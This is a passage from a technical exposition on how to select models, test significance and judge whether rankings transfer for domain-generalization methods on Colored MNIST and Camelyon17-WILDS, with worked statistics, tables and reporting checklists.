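Choosing between runs of the same method is just as hard. Koh and colleagues found that test accuracy varied far more than validation accuracy across runs with identical hyperparameters. They attribute part of this to early stopping. Each run stops at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, which pushes the validation scores, but not the test scores, towards a similar maximum. Early stopping can't be the whole reason, since Galstyan and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two accuracies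 from epoch to epoch. Koh and colleagues conclude that some networks do well at every hospital, but that there is no reliable way to identify them from the training and validation data.

Their search also gave ERM a small advantage. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for ERM and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weights of IRM and CORAL. For both, the lowest weight they tried did best on the validation hospital (1 for IRM and 0.1 for CORAL). An even lower weight, which would make either method closer to ERM, might have done better.

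### When higher ID accuracy means lower test accuracy

Koh and colleagues got higher ID accuracy but lower test accuracy when they selected models on ID data than when they selected models on data from another hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off in detail on Camelyon17-WILDS in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

They started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the benchmark's makers had trained with different seeds. They froze every layer except the last, a linear classifier, and retrained that layer from random weights with ordinary ERM. Using ten retraining seeds per network and training for one to ten epochs produced 1,000 classifiers.

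Those classifiers had very similar ID accuracies, so Teney and colleagues also trained a more varied set. They trained 24 classifiers at a time on the same frozen features and added a term to the loss that penalises similarity between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x} \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h), \qquad h = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the frozen features of patch $x$, and $g_i$ is the larger of classifier $i$'s two class scores. The gradient describes how that score responds to small changes in each feature, and for a linear classifier it is the list of weights for the predicted class. If two classifiers put similar weights on the same features, the product of their gradients is large, which raises the loss, so training pushes them to use different features. Teney and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, which gave a wide range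 of ID accuracies. They repeated this for every network, seed and number of epochs, which gave 24,000 more classifiers.

They then plotted ID accuracy against accuracy at the test hospital separately for each of the ten networks. Among the ERM classifiers, the retraining seed made little difference. For nearly all of the networks, training for more epochs tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy. The pattern was much clearer among the varied classifiers, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak, then fell. The best classifiers for the test hospital were therefore not the ones with the highest ID accuracy.

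The pattern was clearer for some of the ten networks than for others, and even the varied classifiers left large parts of some plots empty. The experiment retrained only the last layer, so whole networks trained for diversity might behave differently. This benchmark also measures ID accuracy on patches from the same slides as the training patches, so some of the decline may occur because the classifier learns the peculiarities of those slides rather than hospital-specific cues.

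Colored MNIST is an extreme case of the same trade-off: 6.5 points are lost for every point gained. Teney and colleagues also prove that, for a linear model, adding a spurious feature lowers the ID loss and raises the OOD loss if the feature changes enough between domains. They found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

#### Why earlier studies missed it

Several earlier studies compared ID and OOD accuracy across many networks without finding a trade-off. Teney and colleagues argue that the networks in those studies were too similar. Researchers often compare architectures, but different architectures can learn much the same features. They also tend to train every network for a fixed number of epochs, which hides changes during training.

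Combining networks in one plot can also hide the pattern. Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, using only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies, the same shape that a large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The differences between pretraining seeds were large enough to hide the smaller decline within each network.

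ID selection similarly hides any trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. If researchers keep only the networks with the highest ID accuracy, they discard every network with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues mention a benchmark study in which researchers first tuned all methods for ID accuracy, reached 98 to 99% with each, and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

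ID accuracy is still useful. On the rising part of the curve, a higher value goes with better OOD accuracy, and a low value can be a sign that the network has learned too little. But a developer who sees only ID accuracy can't tell where OOD accuracy peaks. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, such as accuracy on more than one distribution. They add that the trade-off isn't a fixed limit, since methods with extra knowledge about the task have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiments.

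### Test information in the weights and the search

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual protocol lets information about the test domain into training in two ways: pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs and oracle selection.

To study pretraining, Yu and colleagues compared training only the last layer of a pretrained network with fine-tuning all of it. If a network's test accuracy comes from the training domains, fine-tuning should do better. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, training only the last layer did better, with an average accuracy of 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS, a similar collection, the two approaches were about equal when the test domain was photographs. On sketches, which look much less like ImageNet images, fine-tuning reached 77.1% and training only the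 last layer reached 45.9%. Yu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on photograph-like domains comes largely from the pretrained weights.

Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or pretraining without labels. With MoCo-v2, which pretrains without labels, fine-tuning beat training only the last layer on OfficeHome by 57.3% to 43.4%. This result supports their recommendation less than it appears to, because features learned without labels may just be harder for a linear classifier to use. But the choice of initial weights does affect rankings. Fishr fell from third to eighth among ten methods when Yu and colleagues switched to MoCo-v2 weights and used several test domains on the two largest datasets.

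ImageNet is a less obvious source of leakage for Camelyon17 because its photographs look nothing like stained tissue. The slides used to pretrain pathology foundation models are a greater concern.

Oracle selection can enter a study even when the final hyperparameter search uses only training-domain data. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can look at test results first and use them to narrow the range they search. Citing the makers of the image dataset NICO++, they also object that the usual protocol allows different hyperparameters for each test domain, whereas a deployed model has to handle many domains with one set.

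Their remedy is to test each trained network on several domains. Oracle selection then requires one setting that suits all of them, which is harder to find than the best setting for each. On one group of NICO++ domains, the advantage of oracle selection over ID selection fell from 1.26 points with one test domain to 0.72 with three. On another group, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10.

On Colored MNIST, the oracle's advantage is 6.5 points for ERM and 18.4 for IRM, and more test domains would not necessarily reduce it much. A network that relies only on shape gets 75% accuracy under every colouring rule, so an oracle with several test domains would still choose it. On Camelyon17, adding a test domain would mean testing on both held-out hospitals, which would leave none for validation.

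#### What an oracle score can still show

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz defend a limited use of oracle selection, arguing that a method without a good selection rule may still be a useful step in research, and that its oracle score indicates what it could reach with one. On Colored MNIST, IRM scores 70.2% under oracle selection and ERM scores 58.5%, so IRM can ignore colour far better than ERM when both have equal access to the test domain. The other two selection rules, which lack that access, don't find the IRM networks that ignore colour.

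The comparison is fair only if every method has the same access to test-domain data for model selection. IRM scores 70.2% with oracle selection, while ERM scores 52.0% with training-domain validation. This 18-point gap overstates IRM's advantage, because ERM gains more than six points when it also uses oracle selection. Oracle scores can still be too low, since the 20 hyperparameter settings tried may not include a good one.

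On Camelyon17, an oracle score is much harder to interpret because accuracy varies so much between runs that differ only in their seed. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Koh and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.4 points for ERM, so picking the best of 20 ERM runs by test accuracy would raise the score by about 12 points, from 70% to 82%. Measuring the chosen network on other patches from the test hospital would not correct this, because a network that happens to suit the hospital's stain will do well on those patches too.

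### A reporting procedure

1. Before training, write down the selection rule, the hyperparameter ranges, the number of settings to try and the number of training steps. Give ERM as many trials as the new method. If the ranges come from an earlier paper, check whether its authors used test results to choose them.
2. For Colored MNIST, report training-domain validation and oracle selection in separate columns, and list the accuracy on the reversed domain separately. Limit the oracle to one look per setting at the end of training. Krueger and colleagues, who proposed V-REx, suggest another option, which is to choose hyperparameters on a different dataset. This works only if the two datasets are related.
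3. For Camelyon17-WILDS, choose both the hyperparameters and the stopping epoch on hospital 1. Also report the test accuracy of the networks that ID selection would have chosen, so that readers can see how much depends on the rule.
4. Evaluate on the test hospital only after fixing every choice. If a disappointing result leads to changes and a second evaluation, say so, and treat the new score as an oracle score.
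5. Name the pretrained weights and the data behind them, and use the same weights for every method.
6. Repeat the whole search with new random hyperparameters as well as new seeds. Rerunning only the winning setting leaves out the luck involved in finding it.
7. Save the accuracies at every epoch and publish them for all runs, including the rejected ones. Plot ID against OOD accuracy separately for each pretrained network or seed.

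## Deciding whether one method beat another

Networks that differ only in their random seed can have very different accuracies at the Camelyon17 test hospital, so a method may have the higher average by luck. Training with more seeds can show which method is better at that hospital, but not which would be better at another.

### What ten seeds can settle

ERM's accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over the ten runs by Koh and colleagues. The uncertainty of the average, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 2.0 points. For the difference between two methods with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and $n$ runs each, the standard error is

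$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n} + \frac{s_2^2}{n}}$$

Applied to the WILDS baselines, the formula gives:

| ERM compared with | ERM's lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 1.9 | 3.1 | −4.6 to 8.4 |
| IRM | 6.1 | 3.3 | −0.8 to 13.0 |
| CORAL | 10.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 to 17.5 |

Group DRO could be anywhere from four points better than ERM to eight points worse, so we can't tell which method is better. CORAL is worse than ERM at this hospital with these settings, even allowing for the three comparisons. IRM is probably worse too, but ten runs don't rule out a tie.

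These standard errors reflect only variation between random seeds, because all ten runs of a method share the same hyperparameters. Error bars also include variation from the hyperparameter search if researchers repeat the whole search, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did.

Researchers can work out in advance how many runs they need. Suppose that a new method is truly $\delta$ points better than ERM, and that we want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power). If both methods have standard deviation $\sigma$, each needs about

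$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. For a gain of 3 points and a standard deviation of 6.4, that is about 70 runs per method. With ten runs each, the chance of detecting such a gain is less than one in five. The measured difference would also have to reach about 6 points to be significant, so a true 3-point gain that passes the test will look at least twice as large as it is.

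A gain close to the standard deviation may still be real. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares nine methods on video and audio with three seeds. It treats the best specialized method's 2.02-point lead over ERM as comparable to noise because ERM's standard deviation is 1.59. Three runs are too few to settle the question from the averages. But the same two methods took the top two places under all three seeds, which would happen about once in 1,300 times if all nine were equally good. Those two are probably better than the rest on that dataset, while the methods in the middle often changed rank between seeds.

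### The best of many methods

Suppose 20 research groups each test a new method on Camelyon17 with ten seeds, and all 20 methods are exactly as good as ERM. Picking the best of the 20 averages inflates the score, though by less than picking the best of 20 single runs, because averages vary less. With a standard error of 2.0 points, the best method would appear about 3.8 points better than it is. A leaderboard can therefore show steady progress even if no method improves on ERM.

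A simple correction is to divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of methods. With 20 methods and ten runs each, the winner would then need a lead of about ten points over ERM. The count should include variants that a group tried and dropped, though readers rarely know about these variants.

Another remedy is to rerun the winner and ERM with new seeds and report only the new runs. This removes the advantage of lucky seeds, but not that of having picked, out of 20 methods, the one that happens to suit this hospital's slides.

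### Ten slides, not 85,054 observations

If patches were independent, 85,054 of them would give a very precise score. A network with 70% accuracy would have a sampling error of only 0.16 points. But patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scan, so a network that misreads one of them will often misread its neighbours too. A standard formula from survey statistics shows the effect. With $N$ patches in groups of $m$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between errors in the same group, the data is worth only

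$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

independent patches. Nobody has published $\rho$ for this test set as far as the usual reports go, but even small values matter. With ten equal slides, a correlation of 0.01 leaves the equivalent of about 1,000 patches, and a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 100.

The variation between seeds is also evidence that errors come in groups. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines an image task where networks average 94.42% accuracy and some seeds exceed 95%. The higher-scoring networks are no better on new data from the same distribution, and independent errors on single images explain the spread. On Camelyon17, independent errors would produce a spread of at most 0.16 points between seeds. The observed spread is 40 times as large, so some networks classify tissue from the test hospital better than others.

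Siddique and colleagues measured the uncertainty that comes from the small number of patients. They drew patients at random with replacement, kept each patient's patches together, recalculated the score, and repeated this 2,000 times. Their convolutional network's AUROC at the test hospital was 0.766, with a 95% interval from 0.500 (no better than guessing) to 0.845. Treating the patches as independent would have given an interval of about ±0.003.

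Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise, because a difficult patient lowers both scores. Siddique and colleagues' new architecture had an AUROC 0.180 higher than the convolutional network's, with an interval of 0.108 to 0.432 for the difference. The interval is wide but excludes zero, though nine patients are a weak basis for it. It also leaves out training noise, because the three networks behind each score stayed fixed while the patients varied.

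### One hospital is a sample of one

More slides from the test hospital would make the score there more precise, but averaging over more patches can't remove the effect of the stain and scanner they all share. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* reports that a simple classifier can identify the medical centre from one model's features with 99.3% accuracy.

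To predict accuracy at another hospital, we need to know how much accuracy varies between hospitals, which we can't estimate from a single test hospital. Including the validation hospital gives a rough idea, since ERM reached 84.9% there and 70.3% at the test hospital, although stopping each run at its best validation score exaggerates the gap. If we treat these as two random hospitals, the 95% interval for average accuracy over all such hospitals spans 0 to 100%. Koh and colleagues warn that testing on one other hospital may not be enough.

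The advantage of one method over another can also change between hospitals. CORAL was 1.3 points better than ERM at the validation hospital and 10.8 points worse at the test hospital. Running a hundred more seeds would make both numbers more precise, but we still wouldn't know which is more typical.

#### Rotating the held-out hospital

The obvious improvement is to hold out each of the five hospitals in turn. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues did this with pretrained networks. Averaged over the methods, scores on the easiest and hardest hospitals differed by only 3.5 points. Two hospitals whose slides came from the same scanner were among the easiest, presumably because the training set always included one when the other was held out.

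The results table gives ERM's average accuracy as 95.6% ± 0.0. That margin can't include differences between hospitals, so it is of little use for predicting accuracy at a sixth hospital. Stain augmentation averages 96.4% ± 0.9, and its 0.8-point lead over ERM is smaller than that 0.9-point margin.

Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, trained on one hospital at a time and tested on the other four, with ten runs for each training hospital. Their method uses masks that mark the cell nuclei, and it trains the network to produce similar features for an image and its mask. They compared it with L2D, which learns to generate varied versions of the training images. These are the accuracies when both methods also use colour augmentation, with the spread between runs in brackets:

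| Training hospital | L2D | Nuclear masks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3% (0.1) | 91.8% (0.7) | −2.5 |
| 1 | 87.6% (0.6) | 92.2% (1.6) | +4.6 |
| 2 | 87.7% (1.4) | 92.9% (0.7) | +5.2 |
| 3 | 83.4% (2.6) | 90.4% (1.1) | +7.0 |
| 4 | 92.3% (0.9) | 91.7% (0.5) | −0.6 |
| Average | 89.1% | 91.8% | +2.7 |

Tomar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00002 for this comparison. We get nearly the same value from the table if we treat the 50 pairs of runs as independent, so they probably did the same. But ten runs on the same hospital mostly repeat the same difference. If each hospital counts as one observation, the average gain is 2.7 points with a standard error of 1.8, and the p-value is about 0.2. The nuclear masks clearly help with some of these training hospitals, but it is uncertain whether they would help on average with new ones. With this much variation between hospitals, confirming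 a gain of 2.7 points would take nearly 20 of them.

Five hospitals are enough to show that one method beat another when the gain is large and consistent. Without colour augmentation, the nuclear masks beat ERM by 18 to 37 points for every training hospital. The average gain is 27 points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 35, again using one observation per hospital.

Counting wins is less informative with only five hospitals. *KHiM-Mamba* (2026) trains its whole-slide classification method on slides from the earlier CAMELYON16 challenge and tests it at all five CAMELYON17 hospitals. The method beat the best competitor at each one, by 0.2% to 2.5%. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win every comparison one time in 16, so even winning at all five hospitals misses the 5% significance threshold. According to *nnMIL* (2025), the CAMELYON16 slides came from two of the same five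 hospitals, so only three of the test hospitals were new.

The five hospitals also lack variety. According to Tomar and colleagues, the official training hospitals (0, 3 and 4) all used the same scanner model. Rotating which hospitals are held out at least varies the scanners in training, but it still tests only three scanner models.

Rotating the test hospital also requires choosing a validation hospital in each round. With three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing, there are 20 possible splits. Running ten seeds on each would take 200 runs per method.

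Significance tests on other benchmarks often have the same limit. *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) averages accuracy over four held-out domains and compares matched runs with and without its new component, so its p-values apply only to new training runs on those four domains.

### Precise answers about a single colour rule

On Colored MNIST, anyone can resample the label noise and the colours, and the networks are small enough to train hundreds of times. In the original experiment, IRM's average over ten runs had a standard error of 0.8 points, and its lead over ERM was nearly 50 points. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, V-REx scored only 0.4 points above IRMv1 after ERM pretraining. About 80 runs of each method would be enough to tell whether a gap that small is real.

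Every new draw of Colored MNIST uses the same two colours and flip rates, so the error bar describes what would happen if we repeated this experiment. It doesn't tell us how the method would do with another spurious feature. PI's score on Colored MNIST had an error bar of only 0.3 points, yet the score fell by 20 points once shape was the stronger cue.

To measure how much results vary between spurious features, a researcher would have to build several tasks, each with a different one, such as position or background texture, and count each task as one observation.

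### Crediting a method for steadier results

Some methods mainly reduce the variation between seeds. On Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues tested features from Bonsai, their procedure for learning several cues before choosing among them. They used the official split and five seeds. The table shows accuracy at the test hospital, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Training | Selected on ID data | Selected on the validation hospital |
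|---|---|---|
| ERM from random weights | 66.6% (9.8) | 70.2% (8.7) |
| IRMv1 on frozen ERM features | 69.6% (10.5) | 70.7% (10.0) |
| ERM starting from Bonsai features | 72.8% (3.2) | 74.7% (4.3) |
| ERM on frozen Bonsai features | 78.2% (2.6) | 78.6% (2.6) |
| V-REx on frozen Bonsai features | 77.9% (2.7) | 79.5% (2.7) |
| ERM on frozen Bonsai features, three rounds | 72.9% (5.3) | 73.3% (5.3) |

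The Bonsai features in the middle rows come from two rounds of feature learning. With ID selection, ERM on the frozen features averages 11.6 points more than ERM from random weights, with a standard error of 4.5 and a 95% interval from just below zero to 24. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the five erratic runs from random weights. The ten ERM runs by Koh and colleagues, which used the validation hospital for selection, provide a better baseline. Against those, the gain is 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.3, so it is very likely real at this hospital.

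The lower variation between runs is a separate advantage of frozen Bonsai features. If both methods had the same true spread and accuracies were normally distributed, a difference in spread this large would appear in only about 2.5% of such experiments. Lower variation matters to someone who trains a single network. By the same normal approximation, a quarter of ERM runs would fall below 60%, while only one in 40 runs with frozen Bonsai features would fall below 73%.

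The improvement comes from the features, not the invariance penalties. On the frozen two-round features, ERM, IRMv1, V-REx and CLOvE all scored between 77.8% and 78.2% with ID selection. The number of rounds matters far more than the choice of penalty, since a third round lowered ERM's accuracy by about five points. A developer would need a way to choose that number without looking at test accuracy.

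Whether a small spread across runs shows that a method is steady depends on what changed between the runs. If all the runs share one set of frozen features, the standard deviation measures only the variation from training the last layer. Zhang and colleagues seem to have repeated the feature learning, because they also report a spread of 5.7 points for the networks from the second round. Bonsai trains several networks to produce one, and averaging the predictions of several ERM networks would normally reduce the variation as well. An ensemble of ERM networks trained with the same total compute is therefore a fairer baseline than a single ERM network.

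Steadier training also means later comparisons need fewer runs. Detecting a 3-point gain takes about 12 runs per method when the standard deviation across runs is 2.6 points, compared with about 170 when it is 9.8. Steadier training doesn't reduce the differences between hospitals, though, so a method can still do poorly in every run at a new hospital.

### Checklist for reading a results table

1. Check which domains were used for training. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) keeps the official Camelyon17 test hospital but trains on four hospitals instead of three, so its scores aren't comparable with the WILDS baselines.
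2. Find out whether the number after "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error, and how many runs are behind it. For ERM in WILDS, the two values are 6.4 and 2.0.
3. Divide each difference by its standard error. With ten runs per method, a ratio below about 2.1 doesn't settle which is better. With three runs, the threshold is about 2.8.
4. Count the methods and variants that competed for first place, and expect the winner's score to be too high.
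5. See what the researchers repeated. New seeds, new hyperparameter searches, new patients and new hospitals each cover a different source of luck.
6. Look for results by hospital, or by colour rule, and recalculate the comparison with one observation for each.

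## Whether a ranking carries over to other data

If method A beats method B on Colored MNIST or Camelyon17-WILDS by too much to be luck, we can conclude that A generalizes better to other data only if two more conditions hold. The scores must reflect how well the methods handle shift, rather than tuning, network size or pretraining. The shift in the new data must also resemble the shift in the benchmark, because a method that handles one kind of shift may be useless against another. Researchers have compared results across many datasets and found that both conditions often fail.

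### ERM on seven datasets

Before DomainBed, papers on new methods often reported record accuracies, but they used different networks, augmentations and selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the best published results on four datasets with their own ERM, averaging over the held-out domains:

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Best published method | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
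| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digit | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | style of the picture | 65.5% | 67.5% |

These numbers show that ordinary engineering can outweigh the published advantage of a new method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a 50-layer network, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used an 18-layer one, so the comparison doesn't establish that the specialized methods were useless.

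DomainBed's own comparison is fairer because all nine methods had the same networks, augmentation and number of hyperparameter trials on seven datasets. Under those conditions, well-tuned ERM did as well overall as the specialized methods. Many of the earlier rankings therefore probably reflected training conditions, which would make the first premise false for them. In 2026, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* found a similar pattern on video and audio, where the best specialized method was only two points above ERM.

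But the average over seven datasets mostly reflects one kind of problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of them, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how the label depends on the image. Colored MNIST is the only one where the domain changes that relation. A method that only helps with reversed cues can therefore improve results on at most one of the seven datasets, and would perform much like ERM on the others.

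### Sixteen methods under two kinds of shift

Ye and colleagues compared ERM and 15 other methods separately on two groups of datasets. PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17-WILDS have mainly diversity shift (unfamiliar feature values). Colored MNIST, NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) and a modified version of CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) have mainly correlation shift (changed relations between features and labels).

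A method scores +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it is below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table gives total scores for some of the methods, and their accuracies on three of the datasets. During training, RSC mutes the features that the network relies on most, while SagNet is meant to make the network ignore image style.

| Method | Sum, diversity shift | Sum, correlation shift | Camelyon17 | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
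|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 94.9% | 28.6% | 85.9% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 94.9% | 50.7% | 86.0% |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 95.0% | 30.5% | 85.8% |
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 94.7% | 29.9% | 87.2% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 95.0% | 60.2% | 85.4% |
| V-REx | −1 | +1 | 94.1% | 56.3% | 87.3% |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 95.2% | 32.5% | 87.5% |

No method beat ERM under both diversity shift and correlation shift. Three methods had positive sums under diversity shift and two had positive sums under correlation shift, but all five had negative sums under the other kind of shift.

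The sums are crude, though. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to 0.0, so an accuracy of 81.6% counts as a win over 81.5%. MMD gets +2 because it wins three times, by half a point or less, and loses once, by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita, but its average accuracy on the four datasets is 0.8 points below ERM's. Group DRO's +1 comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy of 32.5% means it still followed colour in about two thirds of the conflicts.

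The individual accuracies are better evidence. The rankings of all 16 methods on Colored MNIST and Camelyon17 have a correlation of about −0.2. It would have to be above 0.5 or below −0.5 to be distinguishable from zero, so a method's rank on one dataset is practically no help in predicting its rank on the other. V-REx is second on Colored MNIST and third from last on Camelyon17. Noise explains part of this, since 15 of the 16 methods are within two points of each other on Camelyon17. Ye and colleagues also selected models differently, using the test domain for Colored MNIST and a separate validation hospital for Camelyon17.

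Neither explanation works as well for CelebA. It has the same kind of shift as Colored MNIST, and Ye and colleagues used test-domain selection for both, but the correlation between the two datasets' rankings is again about −0.2. The correlation between the Colored MNIST and NICO rankings is −0.1. IRM is twice as accurate as ERM on Colored MNIST, but 1.8 points less accurate on CelebA and only a statistically insignificant 1.2 points more accurate on NICO. IRM's average accuracy over the three datasets is 9.9 points higher than ERM's, but it is 0.3 points lower when Colored MNIST is excluded.

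So a ranking may not carry over between two datasets even if they have the same dominant kind of shift. Ye and colleagues cite a theoretical result that IRM improves on ERM only if the test data is sufficiently similar to the training data. A photograph also has many more features than a coloured digit, and a penalty that can separate two cues may fail to separate hundreds.

### Accuracy on the line

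Rankings do carry over very well on some datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues trained about 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large convolutional networks, and measured each one's accuracy on ID and OOD data. They varied the architecture, hyperparameters, training time and amount of data. On many datasets the results lay almost exactly on a straight line:

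$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which converts an accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It maps 50% to 0, 90% to 1.28 and 99% to 2.33, so the step from 98% to 99% is larger on this scale than the step from 58% to 59%. With a slope $m$ of 0.7 and $b = 0$, for example, a model with 90% ID accuracy would have about 82% OOD accuracy, and one with 99% would have about 95%.

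When all models lie on such a line, the ranking on ID data is also the ranking on OOD data. Better ID accuracy is then a reliable route to better OOD accuracy, and a specialized method is only worth using if it puts a model above the line. $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains, was as follows:

| Training data | OOD data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
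| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | later years | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (camera traps), pretrained models | new camera locations | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photographs with random noise | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | test hospital | 0.40 |

Camelyon17-WILDS is one of the clearest exceptions to the correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. $R^2$ stayed at 0.39 when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so random seeds are not the main reason for this spread. Some architectures do consistently better at this hospital than others with equal ID accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation, and strong augmentation reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

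They suspected that the similarity of patches from the same slide or hospital contributes to the OOD variation, and simulated it in CIFAR-10 by taking a small set of photographs and filling the dataset with altered copies. Doing this to the test set increased the variation much more than doing it to the training set. This result fits Camelyon17, whose test set has 85,054 patches from only ten slides.

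$R^2$ also depended on the stopping rule. Stopping each run at its best ID accuracy raised it to 0.77, whereas stopping at the best accuracy on the validation hospital gave 0.46. Miller and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is that selecting models by ID accuracy discards those that would not fit the pattern, as Teney and colleagues found in their work on inverse patterns.

#### Why a line appears, and when it can't

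A simple model shows where the straight line could come from. Miller and colleagues assume two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has ID accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. In the new domain, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

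$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line. The second depends on how closely the shift aligns with the direction the classifier uses. If $\Delta$ is random and the data has $d$ dimensions, the last fraction is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so with many dimensions every classifier is close to the line.

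Colored MNIST breaks the assumption that the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned, because its designers reversed the correlation between color and label that ERM relies on. Miller and colleagues note that the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can become highly non-linear if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models. They add that pretraining data may contain information about the shift, which can lift a model above the linear trend.

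Changes in the noise can also break the linear trend. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with random noise, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. A new stain or scanner could change these correlations in tissue images, but nobody has tested whether that explains the scatter on Camelyon17.

### Can the benchmark expose a misleading cue?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks showing accuracy on the line are misspecified. According to Stanford HAI, they call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the OOD data. In a well-specified benchmark, using spurious features must lower a model's OOD accuracy. The researchers found accuracy on the line in many of the image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS.

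We can check Colored MNIST by calculation. Let $f_{\text{all}}$ be the best classifier for the pooled training data and $f_{\text{stable}}$ the best one that uses only stable features. The benchmark can expose reliance on the spurious feature if

$$\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{stable}}) > \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{all}})$$

When the −90% domain is held out, the two sides of the condition are 75% and 10%, so it holds. As a network relies more on colour, its ID accuracy rises and its test accuracy falls. When DomainBed holds out the +90% or +80% domain instead, both sides are 75%, because the best pooled classifier already relies on shape. Two of the three rounds in the DomainBed average are therefore misspecified in this sense, although the dataset as a whole is the standard example of a spurious correlation.

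Camelyon17 is harder to judge because nobody knows which of its features are stable. An $R^2$ of 0.40 means that its results don't fall close to a line, but this scatter doesn't show that relying on a misleading cue lowers OOD accuracy, since ten unusual slides could also produce it. The declining OOD accuracy among Teney's varied classifiers is better evidence that some features that help on ID data reduce accuracy at the test hospital, at least for networks trained from random weights.

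A straight line also doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of misleading cues. Suppose several networks all follow colour on a fifth of the Colored MNIST images where colour and digit conflict, and differ only in how well they read digits. Each additional point of training-domain accuracy then adds a point of test accuracy, so the line is perfectly straight. Yet even if one of these networks read every digit correctly, it would score only 62% at test, compared with 75% if it ignored colour. Whether a line appears depends on how the tested models differ from one another.

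Whether a ranking carries over also depends on which test images researchers average over. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a gradient-based search to find groups of OOD examples on which the usual trend disappears. In the groups it found, which sometimes made up more than half of the OOD set, models with higher ID accuracy were less accurate. A search for such groups will find some by chance, so the reversed trend has to hold for models that were not used in the search. Some examples are also hard for every model, so the researchers set aside the most frequently misclassified ones, according to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

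For a hospital, such groups could matter more than the average. A method might do better than another on most patches but worse on one type of tumour, so its rank would depend on how common that type is at the next hospital.

### Choosing the most similar benchmark

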